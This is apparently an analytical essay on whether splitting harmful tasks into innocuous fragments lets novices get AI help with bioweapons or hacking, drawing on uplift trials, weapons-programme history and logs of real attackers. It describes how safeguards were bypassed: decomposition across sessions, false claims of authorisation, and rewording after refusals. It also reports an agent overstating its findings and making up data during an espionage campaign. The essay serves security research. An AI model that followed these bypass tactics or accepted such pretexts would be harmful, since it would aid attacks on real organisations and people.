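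The laboratory trial also gave participants Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, along with other companies' models. So models that greatly improved beginners' plans made no detectable difference to how many beginners completed the core laboratory work. The trials involved different people and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a decomposer's later jobs are harder to get help with. Anthropic calls text-based trials imperfect proxies because a real attempt also depends on materials, persistence and practised skill.

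The gap between full help and fragments is also likely to be widest in these trials. With its safeguards off, Claude could take the goal as stated, propose an outline, fill it in and criticise the draft. Someone using a safeguarded model would have to get the outline elsewhere and couldn't show the model the finished plan. The 2.53 figure is best read as an upper limit on what people like these could have gained from fragments with the same model. They might have gained most of that or almost none of it.

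Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues describe, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. For the first three, a non-expert was someone who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. For nuclear scenarios, a non-expert could have taken anywhere from none to two courses. One group planned with a search engine, and another with a model that Amazon was testing before release. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

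The trial confirmed a material improvement only for radiological plans, although plans from all four fields sometimes got ratings comparable to expert instruction. The difference from Anthropic's result in biology could be due to the models, the participants, the rubrics or the rule for what counts as material. The participants also received the scenario and a list of the stages a plan had to cover. This was sensible for grading, but it meant that someone with expertise had already identified the subproblems for them, as in the experiments with models.

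In a planning trial with 15 teams, RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between plans made with and without models from the summer of 2023. Two years later, Anthropic got a different result from a trial with a similar design, so the laboratory result from 2025 may not be permanent either.

### Beginners and hacking

Results went out of date even faster in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which sorted participants into tiers by skill, with novices below "technical" users. Half had AI tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had none. They spent up to eight hours on three simulated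 attacks, each a chain of steps from start to finish.

On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical users. Nearly everyone failed the harder ones, with or without AI. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Novices who finished a challenge with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those who finished without it, but that difference wasn't significant either.

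Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", and think AI gave people basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it helped with every step. This fits the view that a model can most easily provide an outline and a starting point for an unfamiliar task. People stayed stuck on the later steps, which depended on what had already happened.

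Unlike the biology planning trials, this one left the models' safeguards on. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those (about a fifth of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-up messages. The refusals slowed people down. Some of the follow-ups may have split a request into parts, but they could equally have reworded it or explained that this was an exercise. The published summary doesn't distinguish between these.

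This result was out of date by the second half of 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands by itself, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and all of them together for less than $20. The researchers used plain instructions with no real hacking knowledge in them, and stepped in only when a process froze.

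The models were newer, and they were now acting directly instead of advising a person in a chat window. The second change may matter as much as the first. In the trial, a novice had to understand each reply, type the commands and interpret the errors. An agent does all of that itself, so the limits the trial found in people mostly stop applying.

No novices took part in the follow-up, so we can only infer that they could do the same. That inference seems safe for practice challenges, because the instructions needed so little knowledge. But practice systems are built to be broken into, and nobody defends them. If the target were a real company, a defender might notice the attempt, or the model might refuse to help. Splitting up the task would matter only if the model refused.

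*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller trial by Che, Poveda and colleagues, came closer to testing tasks split into fragments. It studied "script kiddies", low-skilled attackers who rely on other people's code. The researchers divided eight hacking tasks into harmless-looking steps, and experts checked that the steps were feasible. Models rarely refused requests made one step at a time, even when the same models identified the safety concern in a separate test.

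Thirty-eight novices then made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with code from mid-2025 models and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.71. The interval excludes 0, which would mean no effect, but the gain could be anywhere from trivial to more than one and a half steps. A second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, also favored the group with the code, but the difference wasn't significant.

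Che and colleagues found that weaker participants benefited most. Among people who worked under both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of their gap to the top performers. If this kind of help were useful only to experts, we would expect stronger participants to benefit most.

However, the researchers split up the task. The trial shows that beginners can get some use out of answers to steps that experts chose, but not whether beginners could have chosen the steps themselves. The finding still matters in practice because many beginners could share one expert's list.

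Other evidence on beginners and hacking is more limited. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) is a case study of one researcher with a background in systems engineering and no hacking experience, who used an AI agent on five competition challenges. The researcher solved four and failed the fifth, which most competitors had also failed. An engineer is better prepared than most beginners, and a study with one participant can't show how much of the success came from the agent.

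A decomposer also has to judge evidence, as defenders did in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025). With help from a model, 34 people looked for fraudulent emails and 24 looked for signs of an intrusion. The help led to fewer false alarms in the first task and fewer missed intrusions in the second. But the model's tone and how definite it sounded also affected whether people trusted it and changed their minds. The same things could easily sway a beginner who has no other way to check an answer when that answer is wrong.

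### The comparison that is missing

A direct test would need three groups of similar beginners: one with the internet alone, one with a model that answers everything, and one with the same model after its developer has trained it to refuse the task as a whole. The beginners would get a goal in everyday language, without a list of stages. The researchers could then measure how much of the benefit survives when people have to split the task themselves:

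share kept = (fragments − internet) / (full help − internet)

In Anthropic's planning trial with Opus 4, scores were scaled so that the internet group averaged 1, and the group with full help averaged 2.53. If a third group working with fragments had averaged 1.5, it would have kept 0.5 / 1.53, or about a third of the benefit. A share near zero would support the expertise objection for that task and those people, while a share near one would mean that refusals were adding very little protection.

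The formula is useful only where full help makes a clear difference, because otherwise it divides by a number close to zero. With mid-2025 models, that rules out the core laboratory tasks, where full help gave hardly any benefit. Hacking exercises would be the easiest place to start, because current agents can finish many of them, a program can grade the results, and a practice network puts nobody at risk.

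Researchers running such a trial would also have to decide whether the third group may use a second, unrestricted model to write the questions. A ban would test what beginners can do alone, but allowing the model would be more realistic and would show whether Gemma-4-31B's success at splitting up hacking tasks carries over when a beginner directs it.

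## What weapons programmes show about hands-on skill

In the 153-person laboratory trial, most beginners failed at the core tasks even though the AI models would answer almost any question. Decades earlier, researchers who study weapons programmes had described a similar problem among trained scientists. Teams with full written instructions, and sometimes with samples of the product, couldn't repeat the original work.

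An attacker who splits up a task gets, at best, a set of correct written answers. If a professional team can fail with those, a beginner probably can too. But most of this history predates modern AI, and the teams struggled for several reasons at once, only some of which would affect an attacker with a chatbot.

### Copying the bomb

The best-known version of the argument concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designing them depends partly on tacit knowledge. They conclude that if designers retired and nobody learned the work from them, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented". The physics textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original invention.

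Some of the evidence comes from attempts to copy the first American bombs. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of one design. Soviet physicists were among the most sophisticated in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain's attempt to copy the bomb also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on that project, and the result differed significantly from the American design.

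These delays don't measure how long it takes to replace missing skill, because the Soviet Union also had to produce the plutonium in a country the war had devastated. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other requirements, including processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. In the British case, some of the people with the relevant experience had come home, so either each of them knew only part of what the original team knew, or something other than skill delayed the project.

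The early history of Los Alamos is more direct evidence about splitting up a task. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Splitting up a task starts with identifying its subproblems, and some of the world's best physicists did this badly. However, they had no earlier bomb to learn from, and subproblems are much easier to identify once somebody has completed the task.

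MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who by then used computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that the programs didn't remove the need for human judgement, and the country had at most a few dozen people with full experience. This is good evidence about maintaining a modern arsenal, but weaker evidence about an attacker who would accept a crude device. The two sociologists say that nothing in their research rules out people putting together such a device reasonably quickly if they take short cuts.

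### Soviet anthrax and a synthetic virus

The more detailed studies of how skill passes between people are of biological weapons programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, describes the Soviet anthrax programme in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff at this state weapons facility were not beginners, and their instructions came from colleagues who wanted them to succeed.

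The plant took five years to achieve production. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the Russian institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site then took another three years of experiments. The final product differed from the original. Similarly, a Soviet smallpox production site had the documents and samples but couldn't manage without the original scientists.

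Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains this by saying that skill is held by individuals, teams and organisations. A person builds up some of it through years of practice and may not be aware of using it. A team that works together develops further skill, which is spread across its members and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation also has habits that help or hinder learning. On this account, nobody could write down everything a successful team knows, because no member knows all of it.

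The same idea complicates a fear from the 1990s, that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would carry their knowledge to hostile states or terrorists. Vogel writes in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* that the ways such knowledge might spread are poorly understood. If much of the skill belonged to teams, one emigrant would take away less than governments feared. But an emigrant could also teach people in person, as the visitors did at Stepnogorsk, so the theory is no reason for complacency.

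In 2002, American virologists made a live poliovirus using commercially available materials, and publication of the work raised fears that anyone could repeat it. *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (Vogel, 2013) reports that the experiment succeeded only after the researchers had developed a "sense" of when one preparation was ready, using cues they could see and feel. People without that experience failed to replicate the work, even with free access to the materials and written protocols. Some virologists who specialise in polio also found the skill hard to acquire.

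Vogel also cites studies of commercial biotechnology in which an innovation typically took 35 years to mature. That figure is probably a poor guide to weapons development, since a company's product has to be safe, legal and profitable. The failed replications are more relevant because the people involved only had to repeat a result others had published.

However, both the Stepnogorsk staff and the people who tried to replicate the virus experiment started from documents, which can't answer follow-up questions. The visiting scientists may have passed on skills that nobody could describe. They may also have spent much of their time answering ordinary questions that the protocol didn't cover, and a good chatbot might have answered those equally well. The history doesn't show how much each kind of help mattered, so it is better evidence against relying on written instructions than against relying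 on an adviser.

The visitors also had an advantage over someone advising an attacker who splits up the task. They knew exactly what the plant was trying to make and could see the equipment, so they could point out problems that nobody had asked about.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Attackers outside governments usually have fewer people and less time than government programmes. The most studied such group is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that killed more than a dozen people with a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its earlier attempts to use biological weapons caused no known deaths.

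Aum's leading scientists had relevant training. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had been a graduate student in virology, and Masami Tsuchiya, the main chemist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Neither had worked in a weapons programme. They had far more training than the beginners in the laboratory trial, but the biological work still failed.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that problems of skill and organisation held Aum back in the same way as state programmes. She adds that secrecy makes these problems worse because it limits how knowledge spreads among the people doing the work. Police attention can also disrupt a programme directly. In her later article, she names Aum, Iraq and the Soviet Union as cases where the threat of detection could lead a programme to pause or move its equipment.

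Aum's failure is evidence that a degree in a related subject isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a lack of tacit knowledge was the cause. Aum may also have made factual mistakes that an expert would have caught in a conversation, and a capable model could help with those. Advice about biology wouldn't fix other possible causes, such as interruptions and poor management.

A lone attacker with a chatbot wouldn't have to keep members from talking to one another, as Aum did, but would also have no colleagues to learn from. Splitting the task brings back some of the drawbacks of secrecy, because an adviser who doesn't know the goal is in much the same position as a member of a secret programme who knows only one part of the work.

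### Three physicists at Livermore

The Nth Country Experiment is the best historical evidence on the other side. In the spring of 1964, Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, asked two physicists with recent doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The name came from American analysts' worry at the time about how many more countries would get the bomb.

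The laboratory expected the project to take a year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified reports, the physicists finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Experts at Livermore judged that the weapon would have worked and produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

Livermore took care to avoid passing on its own expertise. It let the physicists communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because a surprised expression might have revealed that they were on the right track. The physicists succeeded even though this rule removed one of the main ways people pick up tacit knowledge.

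The physicists did have one kind of expert help. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how they wrote down exactly what they wanted to know whenever they wanted to run a test. An intermediary took the request to anonymous weapons designers, who worked out the result. This is quite close to decomposition, because the physicists chose the questions, interpreted the replies and fitted everything together, while people with the protected knowledge answered one narrow request at a time. But the physicists had two advantages that an attacker couldn't count on. The designers had no reason to refuse, and their calculations gave reliable feedback without anybody having to build anything.

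The experiment therefore counts against the strictest form of the expertise objection. The physicists worked out which questions to ask and how to combine the answers without already having the protected knowledge. They also could have finished in less than the three years they took. They passed over a simpler type of weapon that they believed they could have designed much sooner, partly because the harder one was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

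The experiment doesn't rule out a weaker form of the objection, that whoever splits up the task needs advanced training in the field but not the secret itself. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. These three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and the laboratory had picked candidates who could do independent research. They were experts in physics, though new to weapons design, so the experiment didn't test anyone new to both.

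The experiment didn't test building a weapon either. According to one later account, a machine shop could have made the device from the final report, but nobody tried. The plan assumed that a country would supply the plutonium, and an appendix estimated that producing it would cost about $10 million a year at 1960s prices, including the salaries of several hundred people. The experiment covered the first four of a decomposer's jobs but not the fifth, carrying out the result.

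### Can the skill be put into words?

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the most direct modern challenge to this view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND. They argue that AI safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, explains their reasoning. What people call tacit knowledge is a collection of separate abilities, most of which can be described when considered one at a time. If a model can give guidance on each one, the barrier as a whole may be weak.

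Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and learned mostly from the internet, yet he went from the first idea to a working device alone. He therefore did every job that an attacker splitting up a task would have to do, including the physical work. Brent and McKelvey claim that his work was clearly more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

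The case shows that a determined beginner can sometimes learn a dangerous skill without a teacher, but not that the skill was in the text he read. According to the commentary, his own notes show that following instructions wasn't enough, because he had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly work out why something had gone wrong. He seems to have acquired much of the skill by practising. The comparison with virus work is harder to establish than the paper suggests, because the difficulty also depends on how quickly and clearly mistakes show up.

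Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and found that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance. This is compatible with Vogel's account of people who had good instructions for the same virus and failed in the laboratory, because Brent and McKelvey judged only the quality of the instructions. They also held the conversations themselves, so their result doesn't show whether a beginner would have asked the right questions. However, laboratory methods change, and a skill that people copying the 2002 experiment lacked may not matter for a newer method.

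Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this kind of argument defines tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that nobody has written down yet. She argues that even error-free instructions don't give a person the skill to carry them out or adapt them to local conditions.

Part of this disagreement is about what "tacit" means. Under the RAND paper's definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. Every tip a model can supply therefore counts as explicit, and the barrier seems to shrink with each new model. But a list of what people can describe doesn't show how much knowledge remains tacit.

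### Three kinds of unwritten skill

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi as defining tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This definition leaves open whether a skill could be written down, which matters a great deal to an attacker trying to split up a task.

A lot of skill could be written down but hasn't been. For example, the workers at a boatyard may always leave bent ribs to dry for a week before gluing them, and never have recorded this because everyone there knows it. Anyone who knows the habit can explain it in a sentence, and a model might also have learned it from hundreds of scattered complaints by people who glued too soon. Brent and McKelvey's argument is most convincing for this kind of skill.

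Some skills can't be put into words. An experienced builder can say that a steamed rib should "give easily" when flexed, but a beginner who reads this still doesn't know how easily. The "sense" that Vogel describes seems to be this kind of skill.

Other work can be left to another person or a machine. For example, a beginner can buy ribs that are already bent, so only the supplier needs the skill of bending them, which may be impossible to describe.

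In principle, decomposition fails only for skill that can't be put into words, because no answer to a question can convey it. People can still acquire such skill through practice, and good advice about what to try next and what to look for can shorten that practice.

The staff at Stepnogorsk also faced a gap in knowledge rather than skill. Nobody anywhere knew exactly how the process would behave at the new plant, so they had to find out by experiment. An adviser could have helped them plan the experiments but couldn't have told them the results.

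Buying help has its own difficulties. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that Iraq bought key nuclear equipment but then needed time to learn to operate it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a secret programme often has to buy from several suppliers, whose products may not work together. Vogel gives a civilian example from 2008, when a team assembled the genome of a small bacterium. Three companies that specialised in making DNA helped, but the project still took ten researchers several years. Costs and methods have changed since then, but somebody still has to make the purchased parts work together. A purchase also gives the supplier a chance to ask who the customer is, a safeguard that doesn't depend on what a chatbot will answer.

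### Models that troubleshoot better than virologists

A model can help a beginner only if it can supply the practical details that textbooks leave out. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure this ability. Its questions are about troubleshooting laboratory work, and it was one of the tests on which novices with models outscored unaided experts.

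*AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills* (2025), which introduced the test, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts when given the same questions.

Those results are from 2025, and models have improved since. SecureBio later tested an unreleased model that scored higher than any other it had tested. The expert score used for comparison has hardly changed. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives it as 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't need images in a 279-question version of the test.

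AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that these results appear to answer an old doubt about whether models have practical knowledge. Models had already beaten experts on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used in several decomposition experiments, but sceptics could say that it tested only theory. The virology test covers problems that come up at the bench, so the results are strong evidence that models now have a lot of the unrecorded skill.

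The test is weaker evidence about what a beginner could do with that knowledge because, as with WMDP, an expert has already noticed what matters and described it. Most questions in the newer version include an image, so answering them takes some observation, but an expert chose the image.

The experts' low scores also show that the test doesn't measure everything a virologist relies on. A virologist who gets nearly four out of five of these questions wrong can still do virology, presumably by trying things, repeating experiments and asking colleagues.

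A model may also refuse questions it could answer. SecureBio found that two leading models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two related biology tests. Refusals like these would give an attacker a reason to split questions up.

### Coding agents and biological software

Using specialist software is a clearer case of a skill that a machine can replace. Researchers used to distinguish two risks from AI in biology. Chatbots could bring dual-use knowledge to novices, while specialist biological models, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, could help experts do more. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026), a post for the research organisation GovAI, argue that this distinction is breaking down because coding agents can now run the specialist models for people who couldn't run them alone.

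They support this with a small case study. The developers of a public biological model had left certain data out of its training for safety reasons. Lukosiute, who had no background in biology, asked a coding agent to help train the model further on similar data. The work took one weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused or asked about the purpose. The three researchers judge that the experiment doesn't increase current risk, because other public models already perform better.

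Lukosiute gave the agent a goal, approved its plan and stepped in when it went wrong. The agent identified and carried out most of the steps itself, so nobody had to split up the task to get this help.

But Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer, so she was a novice in biology but not in the kind of work the agent was doing. The study had no comparison group, and she had published code that earlier researchers had lacked. The retrained model clearly improved on its training data, but its gain on new data could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.10). Righetti and colleagues acknowledge all these limits and present the study as a proof of concept.

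A broader test supports part of their claim. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents for RAND and found that the agents could carry out initial interactions with biological tools. Lee and colleagues say this could lower the expertise a user needs, and call for further tests of whether agents can design things with the tools.

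Coding may not be the main obstacle. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million, while the protein data behind it took decades of scientific work worth about $12 billion. An AI agent can write the training code in an afternoon, but most of those data came from experiments. A biological model also produces only a design, which leaves an attacker roughly where the Livermore physicists stopped. This is one reason Righetti and colleagues recommend controls where digital designs become physical, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

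### Which cases reach the historians

These arguments all draw on a few known cases, and secrecy affects which cases become known. A failed programme often leaves former staff, court records or abandoned buildings for historians to study, while one that succeeded and stayed secret leaves much less. If 20 secret programmes existed, half of them successful, and outsiders learned about eight of the failures and two of the successes, historians would find a failure rate of 80% when the true rate was 50%.

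Historians can also misread why a programme ended. Cross and Carus (2025) weigh technology against military usefulness and bureaucratic factors in explaining why states adopt biological weapons. A government may be able to build a weapon but drop it because its generals see no use for it, and counting this as a failure of skill would exaggerate how hard the work was. The Soviet anthrax programme wasn't a failure in the ordinary sense either, since the plant did eventually produce the weapon.

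For lone attackers, the bias is probably the opposite, towards successes. A state may keep a working weapon in storage for decades, but an individual who builds one usually uses it, which makes the success public. People who try at home and give up mostly go unnoticed. Breivik is famous because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many others with the same internet access and lack of training tried something similar and failed.

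## Records of real attackers who used AI

Most failed attacks leave no public trace, but attacks by hackers who use AI are a partial exception. Coding tools log what the user typed and what the model did, so investigators who recover a log can see failures as well as successes. They can also see how real attackers respond when the model refuses, which the trials with beginners mostly didn't measure.

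### Logs that attackers left behind

*Keep going bro you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, describes a large collection of these logs from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake.

Some of these attackers split risky work across several sessions and files, and the models' safeguards often missed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* presents this as the main finding, but Talos gives no counts. Talos calls false claims to own the target "one of the most common" methods and mentions splitting tasks as an additional one.

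An attacker who can get help by lying about having permission has little reason to split up a task, because the model will work on the whole thing. The logs show that real attackers split tasks and that this can work, but not how often they do it or whether beginners do it as well as experts.

In the clearest case, the attackers who split up the task already had a detailed plan of the whole attack. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided their campaigns among more than a dozen AI agents with narrow roles and wrote 15 numbered playbooks for the different stages. No agent had the full goal. The operators broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

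Whoever wrote those playbooks had to know the stages and what each one needs from the one before, which is consistent with the expertise objection. But someone without that knowledge may still be able to run a playbook. Talos expects private toolkits like this to become much more common.

### What existing skill added

Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determined how much AI helped. Most of the attackers it describes were somewhere between complete beginners and experts, and several were good at one part of the work and poor at another.

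| Operator | Skill, as Talos judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Builder of a traffic-flooding tool | Little understanding of programming | A basic working tool that was hard to repair |
| Bulk emailer | Intermediate to advanced with email, novice to intermediate at programming | A large mailing system with lasting faults |
| French-speaking data thief | Intermediate at running attacks, novice to intermediate at programming | Data from 54 systems |
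| Portuguese-speaking security tester | Junior to intermediate in security, weaker at programming | About 1.9 million failed password guesses in one attack |

The first operator wanted a tool to overwhelm a target with traffic from many devices at once. The model built a basic version, but devices failed to connect properly and the operator had to ask the model to fix it. By then the real purpose was clear from the conversation and the model kept objecting, so the operator spent a lot of effort persuading it to continue.

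A programmer could have made those repairs without help, but a beginner has to describe the fault to someone or something else, and the description may reveal what the tool is for. Refusals can therefore still slow down a beginner who already has a first version of a tool, especially when its parts have to be combined.

The same operator apparently had access to nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the operator was "eventually" controlling them, which suggests the AI-built tool had captured them. Talos writes only that the operator "seemed to already control" them, so the operator may have gotten them without the tool. Even a crude tool could do real damage with that many devices, though, and Talos thinks the operator could have started selling attacks if the model had kept complying with requests.

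The bulk emailer's case shows how knowledge of a field helps someone judge a model's answers. The system that the model built once showed all 2,050 messages as delivered. A beginner might have believed this, but the emailer didn't, presumably because a list of old addresses always contains some dead ones.

The emailer knew enough about email to judge the model's answers but not to integrate them. After noticing the error, the emailer couldn't fix it and told the model to find the fault. Much of the work in the logs consists of the model repairing problems that its own earlier changes had caused. One fault in how the system identified itself to email providers lasted for the whole period that the logs cover.

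The two people who differed most were both looking for security flaws. One, apparently a legitimate researcher, gave the model a file listing which systems it could test, which kinds of flaw to ignore and what evidence to collect, and got more than 40 documented findings. The other asked for critical flaws of every kind at once and, when the results were disappointing, told the model to "be creative".

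Talos thought the novice's reports were probably of little value and that the novice wouldn't have been able to answer questions about them. But the models cooperated with the researcher and often asked the novice for proof of permission, so some of the researcher's advantage may have come from getting fewer refusals.

### An amateur who broke into 14 companies

A case from June 2026 makes novices look more dangerous. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who had copied AI agents onto someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's files and gave them to OALABS, a group of security researchers. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and evidence that the attacker had broken into at least 14 companies.

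The attacker often gave instructions as vague as "recon this", according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The AI agent worked out which weaknesses to look for, wrote the code, tested whether it had gained access and collected the data. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical skill that the attacker seemed to lack.

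He mostly got this help by claiming that the companies had authorised him to test their security. The logs record only ten blocks for policy violations, nine by Claude and one by Codex, and he got past most of them by rewording the claim. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, which isn't part of a normal security test. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes one refusal he couldn't get past, when he wanted data from the accounts of a particular person and their family.

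The attacker hardly used decomposition in the sense relevant here, because the model accepted a false explanation for the whole task and he didn't need to hide it by splitting it up. The agent then split up the work itself, as it would for any programming job.

The case is closer to the trials in which beginners had a model that would answer almost anything. Most beginners in the laboratory trial still didn't finish the core tasks, but in this case such help was enough to break into real companies, probably because the agent could carry out the work itself and test each step within seconds.

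The attacker was much less successful after the break-ins. He tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency and failed, and nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name and location. These facts are consistent with his being an amateur, but skilled thieves also fail, and people with technical skill can be careless about revealing their identity.

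OALABS had to infer how much the attacker knew from how he wrote, but an experienced hacker might also type "recon this" to save time. His files included several other stolen copies of Claude, which suggests that he had done this before. BGR reports that another AI may have written some of his prompts, so even the better ones may not show what he knew. The researchers had his full session logs and are probably right that he was no expert, but he may not have been a complete beginner.

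### A state-backed campaign that divided the work

The best-known real case of decomposition involved people with far more resources. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

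The group and Claude both helped split up the attacks. The group built a framework that connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools, kept track of each attack and moved it from one stage to the next. Within that framework, Claude divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate individually and gave them to other copies of Claude.

Claude, the safeguarded model, therefore also split up the task. This suggests that a person doesn't have to write every question, but the people who built the framework had already decided how an attack should proceed. They also falsely told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, so we can't tell from the report how much of the help they would have got by splitting up the task without that story.

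Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved three kinds of decision: when to start an actual break-in, whether to use stolen login details to go further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

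How long the operators spent on a decision doesn't show whether somebody less skilled could have made it, though. A specialist may see in two minutes that a finding is worthless, while a beginner might spend an hour on it and still approve it.

The operators' judgement mattered because Claude made serious mistakes. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported. Some checks were easy, such as trying a password, but judging whether a document is secret or valuable takes more knowledge of the target.

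Other security specialists doubted parts of this account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some called it overstated or even "made up". Murray's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) points out that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. Murray adds that many in the industry found the AI's role unclear, and that the AI's errors might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded.

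These are good reasons to treat the 80 to 90% figure as Anthropic's own estimate, which no outsider can check. But they don't make the case better evidence about beginners, because if Claude did less of the work than Anthropic believes, skilled people did more of it.

Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks like this. That was a prediction, because the group in this case was well funded and professionally organised.

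### Have attackers stopped needing skill?

By September 2026, Anthropic was making the claim more strongly. One heading in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". This report includes technical traces for several of its hacking cases, which addresses one of the complaints about the earlier report.

Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who, working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist used Claude to develop a way to exploit a previously undocumented flaw. Anthropic doesn't say what training the activist had, and someone who can direct a campaign like that may already have known a good deal about hacking.

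Another operation included two undergraduates at a Chinese university. Both were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. They were early in their careers, but their training meant they were not complete beginners. Their system also did some of the decomposition itself, using a lead agent to divide up the work and assign it to other agents.

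Anthropic's and Talos' conclusions can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. Anthropic compares one person using AI with the team of specialists that the same campaign would once have needed, while Talos compares skilled and unskilled people who all use AI. One trained person may now be able to do the work of a team, but a beginner with the same model still achieves much less.

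The 2026 report also contains evidence that beginners may not have to work out how to divide the work themselves. The GTG-1002 group had to build its own framework, but several later attackers used frameworks that anyone can download and that reproduce much of the same structure. These frameworks don't supply all of the judgement. Anthropic notes that people still largely chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them.

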